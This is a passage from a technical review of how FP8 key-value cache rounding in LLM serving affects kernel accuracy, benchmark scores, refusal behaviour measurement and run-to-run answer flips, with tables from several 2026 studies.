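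The kernel reads the cache in blocks, so it can't determine the largest logit until it has read them all. It keeps the largest logit so far, m, and computes e^(z − m) for each logit z, which gives a number between 0 and 1. E4M3 rounds anything below 1/1,024 to zero, so a token whose logit is more than 6.93 below m adds nothing to the output. The kernel still includes the token's unrounded weight in the softmax total, so the other tokens' weights do not grow to compensate.

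This can affect many tokens because language models often have attention sinks, a few tokens (usually the first in the text) that receive much of the attention. Lau cites typical gaps of 6 to 13 between a sink's logit and the average logit. A kernel that starts at the beginning of the text processes the sinks first, so m is high for every later block.

Lau simulated a head with 4,096 tokens, four of them sinks, and normally distributed logits. With a gap of 7, the non-sink tokens together held 52% of the attention, and the conversion set 82% of their weights to zero. These were the smallest weights, so they held about 28% of all attention under the same assumptions. With a gap of 10, the non-sink tokens held only 6% of the attention, and nearly all their weights became zero.

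A kernel can avoid this in two ways. It can multiply the softmax output by 256 before rounding and divide the result by 256 at the end, which moves the cutoff to 12.48 below m. Or it can read the text from the end, so that the sinks come last. By then the other tokens' contributions are in a 32-bit sum, which the kernel can scale down with almost no loss. Lau measured the mean squared error of the attention output for a gap of 7:

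| Reading order | Scale | Error at 4,096 tokens (× 10⁻⁵) | Error at 16,384 tokens (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 1 | 5.65 | 2.94 |
| From the end | 1 | 1.70 | 0.32 |
| From the start | 448 | 1.81 | 0.32 |
| From the start | 256 | 1.64 | 0.28 |
| From the end | 256 | 1.64 | 0.28 |

Either change removes nearly all the avoidable error. A scale of 448 does slightly worse than 256 because E4M3 values between 256 and 448 are 32 apart. According to Lau, FlashAttention 3 and 4 already use both changes. FlashInfer reads from the end with a scale of 448, and XQA, the decoding kernel in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, reads from the start with the same scale. Tencent's kernel had neither change until Lau's analysis prompted a switch to 256. The main kernels vLLM uses therefore already avoid the worst of this error.

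The remaining error is ordinary rounding. Lau puts the relative precision of E4M3 at 12.5%, but that figure is the gap between neighbouring values. The largest rounding error is half that, or 6.25%.

The simulation kept queries, keys and values in 32 bits and included no task scores. Zhang measured how the same conversion affects real models, using KL divergence to compare their next-token distributions with those from BF16 (0 means identical). In simulations of three models with a 4-bit cache, rounding the softmax output to E4M3 increased this divergence by at most 5% with the factor of 256, and by 13–30% without it. Most of the error in those simulations came from the 4-bit cache.

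### Storage alone compared with the full FP8 path

Even after the accumulation fix, FP8 attention can lose more accuracy than rounding the stored cache explains. Zhang tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 retrieval problems with 120,000 tokens of context. In vLLM 0.33, the model solved 44% with a BF16 cache and 31% with the default FP8 path on Hopper, which uses FlashAttention 3 and also rounds the query. In a simulation that rounded only the stored keys and values, with one scale per layer, accuracy fell by 3 points, which is well within chance variation.

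Zhang did not determine how much of the 13-point loss came from the FP8 query and how much from vLLM's fixed scale of 1.0. The softmax conversion also differs between the two set-ups. Rounding the query should raise the typical logit error by only about 40%, so it does not obviously explain the whole difference. Each configuration ran once, on one model. Still, the result is a reason not to substitute a storage-only simulation for FP8 attention at long context.

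### Caches with latent attention

DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K3, two much larger open-weight models, use multi-head latent attention, which caches one compressed vector of 512 channels per token instead of separate keys and values. All heads share this vector and use it as both key and value. Another 64 channels act only as a key and normally carry the rotary position encoding. In FP8, DeepSeek-R1's cache takes 35,136 bytes per token, about half as much as the cache of the far smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

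Ni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *NVFP4-MLA* that the 64 rotary channels produce most of the error when the cache is stored in the 4-bit format NVFP4. In the first few latent-attention layers, the largest value in these channels is 3.9 to 125 times the largest in the other 512, and the rotary values vary sharply from token to token. The researchers stored a second 4-bit number for each rotary channel to correct the first, which reduced the squared error of the whole cache by 60% in DeepSeek-R1 and 66% in Kimi-K3.

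The large values do not have to come from the rotation. Kimi-K3 keeps the same 64 channels but applies no position encoding to them, and its outliers are in the same place.

Ni and colleagues did not map the error of a full FP8 cache in this way. E4M3 errors grow with the size of the number being stored, so the largest absolute errors should also fall in the rotary channels. Storing just these channels in E4M3 left roughly a twelfth of the squared error that NVFP4 did, so the errors should be much smaller than with NVFP4. Errors in the rotary channels change the attention weights but do not enter the output directly, because attention takes its values only from the other 512 channels.

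Average benchmark scores on both models stayed within 0.33 points of BF16 when the cache and the attention products were both in FP8. Kübler and colleagues saw a small but consistent drop on Kimi-K2.5, another latent-attention model, when they left the FP8 scales uncalibrated. These results extend the evidence to large models only for task accuracy, as neither group measured refusals.

### Whether prefill reads rounded keys and values

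An FP8 cache can change the first token of an answer, which is often the start of a stock refusal, only if prefill reads rounded keys and values. Prefill does read them in vLLM with FlashAttention 3. Kübler and colleagues found that their accumulation fix changed prefill speed, which could happen only if prefill used the FP8 kernel.

Zhang's tests of vLLM 0.33 also suggest that prefill uses some FP8 keys and values. A server can calculate the probability of each prompt token during prefill, without generating an answer. These probabilities were enough to reveal that Qwen2-family models fail with an FP8 cache. On six other models, FP8 raised perplexity by 0.04–0.95%. Neither effect would appear if prefill used only the original keys and values.

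Part of the effect could come from chunked prefill, which vLLM uses by default. The server splits a long prompt into chunks, and each chunk attends to the ones before it. Even if a kernel uses the original values for the current chunk, it would read rounded copies of earlier chunks from the cache, as it would with a reused system prompt.

Amazon's version of vLLM uses unrounded keys and values during prefill, so the first output token stays the same when it processes a fresh prompt in one pass. Zhang's 4-bit add-on for vLLM also does its prefill arithmetic in BF16, but it reads the rounded cache after converting it back, so the first output token can change.

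### Faults that users have reported

Zhang cites an issue, opened on vLLM's public tracker in April 2026, reporting that an E5M2 cache with default scaling corrupts the output of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL without an error message. Both models take images as well as text. The issue was still open on 20 November.

E5M2's wide range makes clipping an unlikely cause, but its coarse steps would worsen the Qwen key-bias problem. Zhang added results to the same bug report showing that an E4M3 cache also fails on text-only Qwen models, but this does not prove that the image models fail for the same reason.

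Another bug affected TurboQuant and UltraQuant, two families of low-bit cache formats in vLLM. If a request with part of its text already in the cache was processed in the same step as a longer new prompt, the server answered without using the cached part. Chunked prefill could trigger the same bug. In Zhang's tests, a proposed fix raised the number of correct answers from zero to four out of four for each trigger. In a benchmark, this bug would look like severe quantisation damage, although rounding did not cause it.

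vLLM can also change kernels without the operator noticing. With an FP8 cache and the FlashInfer option on Hopper, it normally decodes with XQA, but if it can't reach an NVIDIA server over the network, it switches to a different kernel without reporting an error. Two machines with identical settings can therefore run different kernels. According to another issue, from November 2026, the default FlashAttention 3 path on an H100 is about 11% slower than FlashInfer with an FP8 cache, and its outputs vary from run to run.

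### Per-head scales and skipped layers

vLLM now accepts a separate scale for each key-value head when it uses FlashAttention 3. Separate scales can prevent clipping in one head without pushing another head's small values towards zero. Kübler and colleagues did not use them in their accuracy tests, so their results do not show how much per-head scales help.

Tests confirm that a better scale does not repair the Qwen failure. The largest first-layer key in DeepSeek's 7B model built on Qwen is about 186, already well within the E4M3 limit of 448. When Zhang ran this model with a calibrated scale in llama.cpp, a separate open-source program for running models, the model solved none of 200 maths problems.

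Keeping selected layers in BF16 worked much better. Zhang tested this in vLLM on the first 200 problems of MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. With every layer in FP8, DeepSeek's 7B and 1.5B models and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored between 0 and 1.5%. With only the first layer in BF16, they scored 71.5%, 61.0% and 72.0%. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct recovered less fully on GSM8K, rising from 1.2% to 52.8%, compared with 60.0% in BF16. In a 32-layer model, keeping one layer in BF16 makes an FP8 cache only about 3% larger.

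Keeping the first layer's keys in 16 bits also fixed the failure in llama.cpp, whose FP8 cache code is unrelated to vLLM's. DeepSeek's 7B model scored 72.5% with 16-bit keys, 0.5% with E4M3 keys, and 72.5% with only the first layer's keys in 16 bits. The failure must come from how poorly these models' keys fit the E4M3 format, because a bug in one kernel could not explain it in both programs.

Kübler and colleagues gave vLLM an option to skip FP8 in chosen layers, mainly for speed. Some layers in the GPT-OSS models attend only to the latest 128 tokens, which is too few for FP8 to save time. On gpt-oss-20b, each additional token of context added 80% as much decoding time as in BF16 when every layer used FP8, and 71% as much when the short-range layers stayed in BF16. For some models, the option crashes FlashAttention 3. A proposed fix was still awaiting approval in late November 2026.

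### From numerical error to changed tokens

A kernel test usually feeds the same queries, keys and values to the FP8 kernel and to a high-precision reference, then compares the outputs. Zhang did this for FlashAttention 4 and found that the kernel's error was smaller than the error from rounding the query to E4M3. This kind of result can rule out a serious arithmetic fault at the lengths tested, but it can't show whether a model still answers well with a rounded query.

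The test data also affect which bugs a test finds. Zhang's random-number tests missed a problem that appeared with real Llama-3.1-8B data, where thousands of small attention weights next to a strong sink fell into the range where FP16 loses precision. The random-number tests did catch the problem with the 1,024 offset, but only once the sums covered thousands of tokens. The prompt-probability check that detected the Qwen failure could not detect the bug that caused cached text to be ignored, because that bug occurred only with a particular mix of requests. None of these tests covered refusals, and Zhang warns that a low-precision cache can remove refusals while perplexity barely changes.

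Even without FP8, small numerical differences can change the generated text. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared decoding from an FP16 cache with recomputing attention over the whole text at every step. Both methods implement the same formula but add numbers in different orders, which affects floating-point rounding. The models were LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-2B, all small and fairly old.

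In a controlled test with 600 maths problems per model and 32 decoding steps each, the two methods chose different tokens 1.0–1.2% of the time, with a mean KL divergence of 0.11–0.12. In 32-bit arithmetic, the methods chose the same tokens throughout, and the divergence fell to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. This supports the explanation that rounding caused the differences.

The effects in their main experiment were much larger and are harder to attribute to rounding. All 31,500 pairs of answers diverged, and the mean KL divergence was above 10. In Mistral, the internal vectors from the two methods were almost unrelated after the first layer, although the measured error in a single sum was only 0.036%. The two runs were probably processing different tokens or positions by that point. The low accuracy, between 1 and 7%, is easier to explain, since the test cut answers off after 128 tokens.

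Even the 0.11 in the controlled test is about 30 times the divergence Zhang measured when rounding Llama-3.1-8B's whole cache to E4M3. A few very large differences after the two texts had separated could explain the gap. If 1% of steps had a divergence near 10, the average would be about 0.1. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much rounding changes each step. The 32-bit comparison is more informative because it shows that a 16-bit answer can depend on the order of addition. A token that changes with an FP8 cache might also have changed in 16 bits if the kernel had added the same numbers in another order.

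## Benchmark scores with an FP8 cache

Rounding the cache changes some of the tokens a model writes, but the new answer can be as good as the old one, so researchers compare the model's benchmark accuracy with each cache format. For most models tested in 2026, an FP8 cache lowered the average score by less than two percentage points, often too little to distinguish from chance. The clearest exceptions are the older Qwen models with large key biases, which lost nearly all their accuracy.

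### The vLLM team's tests

Kübler and colleagues ran the broadest evaluation of vLLM's FP8 attention, using E4M3 with every scale set to 1.0. The models sampled tokens with the settings their developers recommend, so answers could vary between runs. To average out this variation, the team ran AIME25 and LiveCodeBench ten times and the other tests five times. They tested each main model with 16-bit weights and again with weights and activations in FP8.

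The reasoning tests combine short prompts with answers that often run to tens of thousands of tokens, so the cache holds mostly the model's own text. The four benchmarks are MATH-500 (maths), AIME25 (harder maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking lost at most 1 to 2 points. Its worst result was on GPQA Diamond, where it kept 97% of its BF16 score. Qwen3.5-27B lost at most 0.7 points. Rounding probably changed many tokens in answers this long, but most of those changes evidently did not make the result wrong. A model can word a step differently, or correct a mistake later, and still reach the right answer.

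For long contexts, the team used MRCR, an OpenAI test in which a model reads a long conversation with several near-identical requests and has to reproduce the reply to one of them. Here the prompt fills almost the whole cache and the answer is short. The team summarised each model by the area under its curve of score against context length:

| Model | Longest context (tokens) | GPU generation | Score kept, 16-bit weights | Score kept, FP8 weights |
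|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 128,000 | Hopper | 97–98% | 97–98% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 256,000 | Hopper | 94% | 98% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 256,000 | Blackwell | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 million | Hopper | about 100% | about 100% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct did worst. In *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, Kurtić, Goin and Marques report scores of 45.8% in BF16 and 43.1% in FP8, a gap within the variation between repetitions. The model's BF16 scores are also erratic, with a higher score at 32,000 tokens than at 8,000. But FP8 scored lower in all four combinations of weights and GPU, so a small loss is probably real. Kübler and colleagues advise operators to consider keeping BF16, or calibrating, if uncalibrated accuracy falls below 95%. With 16-bit weights, this model is already below that threshold.

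The result for Llama-3.3-70B comes mostly from shorter texts. Kurtić and colleagues report that its BF16 score at 128,000 tokens is below 10%, so FP8 can't lower it by much. The high average therefore doesn't rule out serious losses near the end of a context window, like the 13 points that Llama-3.1-8B lost at 120,000 tokens in Zhang's test.

### Large models with latent attention

Kimi-K2.5, which uses latent attention, scored slightly lower on MRCR with FP8 than with BF16 at every context length. The error bands overlap, but if FP8 had no real effect, the score would probably have risen at some lengths. With six lengths, for example, all six would fall by chance only one time in 64. Kübler and colleagues call the loss systematic. They did not report a run with calibrated scales, and Kimi-K2.5 used a different attention kernel from their other models, so the cause could be the scales, the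 kernel or the format itself.

Ni and colleagues compared FP8 and BF16 latent attention on nine tasks. FP8 averaged 0.06 points lower on DeepSeek-R1 and 0.33 points lower on Kimi-K3. The changes on single tasks are larger:

| Task | Repeats | DeepSeek-R1, BF16 | Change in FP8 | Kimi-K3, BF16 | Change in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 64 | 80.07 | +0.09 | 93.66 | −0.16 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 5 | 39.53 | −1.60 | 73.96 | −0.27 |
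| AIME 2025 (maths) | 64 | 87.14 | +0.46 | 96.20 | −0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 8 | 71.31 | +0.44 | 57.49 | −0.17 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8 | 42.60 | −0.33 | 58.48 | −0.29 |
| RULER (long context) | 1 | 92.97 | −0.30 | 97.00 | +0.06 |
| MRCR (long context) | 3 | 36.35 | +0.86 | 85.02 | −0.64 |
| AA-LCR (long context) | 64 | 52.52 | +0.10 | 81.75 | +0.44 |
| τ²-Bench (tool use) | 8 | 35.75 | −0.33 | 78.84 | −1.35 |

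DeepSeek-R1's average barely changed because five gains nearly cancelled four losses. On Kimi-K3, seven of the nine scores fell. The largest losses were on instruction following and tool use, but neither was large on both models. Some of the changes are clearly due to chance. The same paper's corrected 4-bit cache scored 2.3 points above BF16 on τ²-Bench with DeepSeek-R1, and rounding to 4 bits is unlikely to make a model better at using tools.

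### Tests by developers of rival methods

Kübler and most of the co-authors work for Amazon or Red Hat, and they tested an FP8 path that they had improved themselves. Three of them also wrote the TurboQuant study, which again recommends FP8. They published the kernel failure and the Kimi-K2.5 loss, but tests by people with an interest in the opposite result are a useful check.

Du and colleagues, who developed a 4-bit cache that competes with FP8, tested vLLM's FP8 cache on seven benchmarks. It averaged 1.5 points below BF16 on Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 1.3 points below on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. It scored lower in 13 of the 14 comparisons, and the largest losses were on LiveCodeBench, at about 3 points for each model. Kübler and colleagues had already tested the 30B model and found a similar loss. The two groups used different GPUs and partly different benchmarks, so a loss of 1 to 2 points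 is fairly well established for that model.

Du and colleagues also tested two much larger models, both with FP8 weights, on three benchmarks. GLM-4.7, which has 355 billion parameters, lost 1.0 point on average. Hy4-preview, which has 770 billion parameters and uses latent attention, lost 0.1 points.

*SplitZip* (Guo and Joshi, 2026) reports heavier losses. The paper proposes a lossless way to compress the cache, and for the FP8 comparison Guo and Joshi rounded only the prompt's part of it to E4M3. Accuracy fell in all five comparisons, by 1.5 to 4.7 points on the long-document test LongBench-v2 and by 14.3 points on hard LiveCodeBench problems. However, the percentages are consistent with samples as small as 133, 64 and 14 questions. With samples that small, each drop would be only two or three questions, and the 14.3-point loss would be a fall from seven correct programs to five. The drops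 in all five comparisons still suggest some loss, but its size is very uncertain.

### Context length and calibration

Perplexity can reveal effects too small to show up in benchmark scores, because it uses the model's prediction for every token of a text instead of one grade per question. *CarrierKV* (2026) measured it on books with keys in FP8. On Qwen3-4B, FP8 keys added 0.10 to perplexity in the first 4,000 tokens of a 32,000-token text, and 0.27 in the last 4,000. On Llama-3.2-3B, the increase grew from 0.10 to 0.24 over 64,000 tokens. On these two small models, rounding therefore raises perplexity more as the context gets longer, but still far less than a failing cache does.

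*Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) gives the most direct evidence on calibration. It tests a 27-billion-parameter hybrid model in which only 16 attention layers have a key-value cache and another 48 layers use a different kind of memory. With an FP8 cache at a scale of 1.0, all scores on six groups of tests stayed within the spread between four random seeds. Perplexity at 32,000 tokens rose by 0.13 with 16-bit weights and by 0.41 in a version with 4-bit weights and activations. Calibrated scales reduced the 0.41 increase to 0.07 without slowing the model.

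A scale of 1.0 can therefore reduce a model's precision measurably but not enough to change its benchmark scores, which may explain part of the engineers' disagreement about calibration.

### Where formats below 8 bits fail

Kurtić and colleagues tested four versions of TurboQuant, which rounds keys and values to between 3 and 8 bits and converts them back to BF16 for attention. These are their MRCR results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct:

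| Cache | Key bits | Value bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 16 | 45.8% |
| FP8 | 8 | 8 | 43.1% |
| TurboQuant k8v4 | 8 | 4 | 43.0% |
| TurboQuant 4bit-nc | 4 | 4 | 42.3% |
| TurboQuant k3v4-nc | 3 | 4 | 33.5% |
| TurboQuant 3bit-nc | 3 | 3 | 31.2% |

The score drops most when keys go from 4 bits to 3. With values fixed at 4 bits, reducing keys from 8 bits to 4 lowers the score by 0.7 points, and reducing them from 4 to 3 lowers it by another 8.8. Then reducing the values from 4 bits to 3 lowers it by only 2.3. This fits the arithmetic of attention, in which key errors become more harmful than value errors once they are large.

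Scores fall most on hard tasks with long answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the two versions with 3-bit keys scored about 20 points lower on the hardest maths and programming tests, but only about 4 points lower on the easier MATH-500. MiniMax-M2.7, which has more than 200 billion parameters, lost up to about 8 points. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern with a 3-bit integer cache on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from 2025. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 60.8% to 48.5%, but testing only on MATH-500 would have missed the problem, because that score rose from 96% to 97%.

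Small, older Qwen models with large key biases fail first. Liu and colleagues compared two models that DeepSeek had trained on the same example answers, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. With the same 4-bit method, the 7B Qwen model lost 57 points on average, while the 8B Llama model gained 0.4. The 14B and 32B Qwen versions lost less than one point. At 3 bits, every model they tested lost accuracy, including the 70B Llama model, which lost 2.9 points with the same method.

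Li and colleagues found a similar order using perplexity. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit integers, which broke Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, raised Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's perplexity only from 6.65 to 6.83 and Mistral-7B's from 8.28 to 8.29. Whether a model belongs to the Qwen family is therefore a poor guide by itself to how well it tolerates a lower-precision cache. At 2 bits, perplexity rose in all nine models they tested.

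The method can also matter as much as the number of bits. In Du and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, vLLM's standard NVFP4 cache averaged 8.5 points below BF16. Their own NVFP4 cache, which keeps some tokens in BF16 and reduces the errors in queries, keys and attention weights, averaged 0.4 points below BF16 and scored higher than FP8.

No single benchmark can be relied on to reveal a failing cache. Ni and colleagues found that plain NVFP4 lowered Kimi-K3's score from 57.5% to 10.7% on LiveCodeBench and from 58.5% to 2.3% on SciCode, but only from 97% to 96% on RULER. On Qwen3-4B with vLLM's NVFP4 cache, RULER fell the most, from 96% to 80%.

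Some developers already use an FP8 cache as the baseline. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two of its own models, compares quantised versions with a model that has BF16 weights and an FP8 cache. Over 35 benchmarks, a version with 4-bit weights kept a median of 99.52% of the reference score with an FP8 cache and 99.36% with an NVFP4 cache. The medians differ by only 0.16 percentage points, but because the reference model also has an FP8 cache, the comparison cannot show how FP8 affects scores relative to a 16-bit cache. According to Du and colleagues, DeepSeek used an NVFP4 cache while post-training DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A model trained with a quantised cache may tolerate rounding better than one whose cache is quantised only after training.

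### Agents, conversations and other languages

A cache error can affect an agent's later steps, because a model that calls the wrong tool or misreads a file then has to work with the consequences. Only one 2026 study, *UltraQuant* (Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues), appears to have tested a coding agent with an FP8 cache. It used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, in which an agent edits a software project to fix a reported problem and automated tests grade the result. MiniMax M2.5 solved 62 tasks with a BF16 cache and 62 with FP8. Qwen3-235B solved 28 with BF16 and 21 with FP8.

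A drop from 28 to 21 tasks solved would be serious if it held up, but two independent samples of 100 tasks would by chance differ by seven or more about one time in four. Two 4-bit caches solved 27 and 24 of the same tasks, so loss of precision alone does not explain the FP8 result well. Chakrabarti and colleagues kept the first two and last two attention layers in BF16 in every compressed cache. There is no coding-agent result for a cache that uses FP8 in every layer.

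*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that 4-bit weights can leave a coding agent's final accuracy unchanged while altering which tools it uses and how it fails. Counting solved tasks can therefore miss changes in an agent's behaviour. The study quantised weights, not the cache, so it is only a reason to check whether an FP8 cache has the same effect.

The τ²-Bench results on DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K3 are the main evidence for tool use more broadly. *TriAxialKV* (2026) tested function calling and operating a computer through screenshots, but compared BF16 only with 4-bit and 2-bit caches.

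No published test seems to track the quality of ordinary conversation over many turns with an FP8 cache. MRCR is formatted as a long conversation, but the model only has to retrieve one reply at the end. Ni et al. and Chakrabarti et al. each replayed recorded sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but they measured speed and memory use, not the quality of the answers.

Evidence on languages other than English is almost as limited. The only partly non-English test is LongBench Pro, a bilingual long-context benchmark that Du and colleagues used. All four of their models scored 0.6 to 2.4 points lower on it with an FP8 cache, but the paper reports a single combined score for both languages, and the length of the texts alone could explain the loss.

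Guo and Joshi listed the 16 most common exponents in Qwen3-32B's 16-bit cache for English text. The same 16 covered 99.86% of the numbers in the cache for English, 99.75% for Chinese and 99.78% for Arabic. This is indirect evidence that FP8 rounding errors are of similar size in all three languages. Answer quality could still fall more in some languages than in others, because the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens may be closer together in a language the model handles less well.

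### How small a loss these tests can detect

AIME25 has only 30 problems, so ten repetitions give 300 answers. For a model that gets about 84% of them right, the standard error is at most 2.1 points for the average and 3 points for the difference between two formats. The true error is smaller, because a model solves some problems every time and others never, but it is still comparable to the 1 or 2 points by which FP8 seems to lower the score. Zhang ran DeepSeek's 8B Llama model on MATH-500 three times with the same BF16 cache and got 67.0%, 67.6% and 68.4%. Zhang treats a difference of up to 3 points between single runs as no evidence in either direction.

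More repetitions reduce this noise, but they cannot make a small set of questions representative. They also cannot reveal changes that cancel out. A score records only how many answers are right, so it stays the same if rounding makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right.

### What the scores imply about refusals

These results suggest that an FP8 cache usually lowers maths, science and programming scores by no more than 2 points, provided the model has no extreme key outliers and the kernel is sound. Long-context retrieval is preserved less reliably. The evidence covers some of the largest open-weight models, including Kimi-K3 and Hy4-preview.

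These benchmarks do not measure refusals, because their questions are harmless and a model should always answer them. An FP8 cache could make a model comply with one in ten of the harmful requests it used to refuse without changing any score in these studies. IFBench comes closest because it tests whether a model follows explicit constraints, but that is a different skill from refusing harmful requests.

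Cache errors too small to disturb difficult maths could still disturb a refusal, because the two may have different margins for error, which benchmark scores don't measure. A reasoning model has thousands of tokens in which to correct a mistake, whereas the first few words of a reply often determine whether it refuses. However, a model may be so likely to refuse a plainly harmful request that rounding the cache makes no difference.

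Determining whether an FP8 cache changes refusals requires tests with harmful prompts, and researchers have run almost all of those on small or older open-weight models. Very little refusal data exists for the large models with the most reassuring benchmark scores.

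## Changed answers measured against ordinary serving noise

A benchmark score can stay the same while many individual answers change, so some researchers count flips, which are prompts whose graded outcome differs between two configurations. Answers also change after a server restart with identical settings, even at temperature 0. A flip rate for an FP8 cache therefore means little without the flip rate between identically configured runs for comparison.

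### Why temperature 0 does not fix the answer

At each decoding step, the model gives every candidate token a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature 0, the server always picks the token with the highest logit (greedy decoding), so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

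In practice it often doesn't, because a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a BF16 example in which adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 together before adding 1 gives 1.0078, but adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1.

The order of addition changes because servers process many users' requests together in batches of varying size. A kernel can give each GPU core whole sums when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and then add the partial results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identifies varying batch size as the main reason that servers give different answers at temperature 0. The kernels produce identical results when run twice on the same batch, but a user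 can't control how many other people are using the server, and that number affects the last digits of the logits.

Those digits matter when two tokens nearly tie. Suppose tokens A and B have logits of 15.02 and 15.00 in exact arithmetic. If they were the only possible tokens, their probabilities would be 50.5% and 49.5%. In one batch, rounding raises both logits by 0.01, and the server picks A. In another, rounding lowers A's logit to 15.01 and raises B's to 15.02, so the server picks B.

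Errors of this size are realistic. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 and found that a logit typically differed by about 0.026. If the errors in the top two logits are independent and normally distributed, a lead of 0.02 reverses about 29% of the time, and a lead of 0.2 less than once in ten million. With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 of 100 maths answers differed between the formats. In 30 of those 59, the top two logits were exactly equal in BF16 at the point where the two texts first differed.

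After one token changes, the texts usually diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they rarely matched again for more than a few tokens. This happens in large models too. Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

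Noise has more chances to change the result when a model reasons at length. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek's 7B Qwen model, which fails with an FP8 cache, in 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In BF16, more than 90% of its MATH-500 answers differed between at least two combinations, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. Its accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME24 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations.

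The noise also enters the cache. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Repeating 60 prompts one at a time changed no answers, but running prompts in batches of four changed 104 of 150 within 128 tokens. The paper also tested speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several tokens with little compute and checks them in one pass of the model. Checking four guesses at a time changed 61 of 100 answers. Recomputing the near-tied token choices one token at a time still left 58 answers different, because the cache still held keys and values from the multi-token passes. Rebuilding the cache one token at a time removed every difference. So even a 16-bit cache contains small errors that depend on how the server scheduled the work.

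### Kernels that remove the noise

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts about Feynman. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in SGLang. In 50 trials with Qwen3-8B, one test prompt produced up to 18 different outputs without the new mode and one with it.

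Making output reproducible slows serving by widely varying amounts. In a Thinking Machines Lab test, a workload took 42 seconds instead of 26, and LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34%. Gond and colleagues found that one request that needed reproducible output cut the throughput of an 11-request batch by 56%, because every request had to use the slower kernels. They propose decoding at full speed, periodically rechecking recent tokens in a batch of fixed shape, and going back if a token differs. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the ordinary kernels but fixes the shape of the batch, and *CoRun* (2026) relies on padding and scheduling. *Vosti* (2026) points out that kernels alone are not always enough, because the scheduler and the cache must also supply them with the same inputs each time.

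According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the server's batch-invariant mode runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the Ampere generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware. The mode is slower, but researchers can usually accept that because any difference between two runs then comes from the setting they changed.

### The "Exact on Paper" study

*Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of an FP8 cache against the noise floor. Rane served Qwen3-4B-Instruct in vLLM 0.33 on a consumer GPU. Each configuration answered 3,380 questions at temperature 0: 1,319 from GSM8K, 500 from MATH-500, 1,140 from the multiple-choice test MMLU, and 421 programming problems. The reference configuration, with a BF16 cache, averaged 85.94%.

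Rane ran the reference three times in fresh processes. Pairs of these runs disagreed on whether an answer was correct for an average of 1.38% of questions, which is the restart floor. Two more runs used the same questions in a different order, which changed the batches. These runs differed from the three restarts on 1.72% of questions, which is the scheduling floor.

Each of the other runs changed one setting. Seven should have no effect in exact arithmetic, including prefix caching, which reuses the cache for a shared opening, and three ways of guessing tokens for speculative decoding. The last two, an FP8 cache and FP8 weights, reduce precision. Rane included FP8 weights as a control known to alter the model.

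| Configuration | Flip rate | 95% interval | Accuracy change (points) | Texts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions reordered, first order | 1.68% | 1.31–2.09% | +0.22 | 28.8% |
| Questions reordered, second order | 1.76% | 1.36–2.15% | +0.22 | 29.2% |
| Prefix caching | 1.62% | 1.26–2.03% | −0.02 | 29.6% |
| Prefill in chunks of 512 tokens | 1.60% | 1.25–1.98% | +0.10 | 29.2% |
| At most 16 requests at once | 1.47% | 1.13–1.85% | −0.23 | 28.5% |
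| CUDA graphs (recorded GPU operations) off | 1.77% | 1.39–2.19% | +0.13 | 31.0% |
| Speculative decoding, guesses from earlier text | 1.78% | 1.39–2.20% | −0.02 | 29.5% |
| Speculative decoding, EAGLE-3 | 1.63% | 1.27–2.02% | +0.42 | 29.3% |
| Speculative decoding, small draft model | 1.68% | 1.29–2.07% | +0.28 | 29.0% |
| FP8 cache | 3.36% | 2.80–3.96% | +0.13 | 54.2% |
| FP8 weights | 3.38% | 2.80–4.01% | −0.29 | 55.4% |

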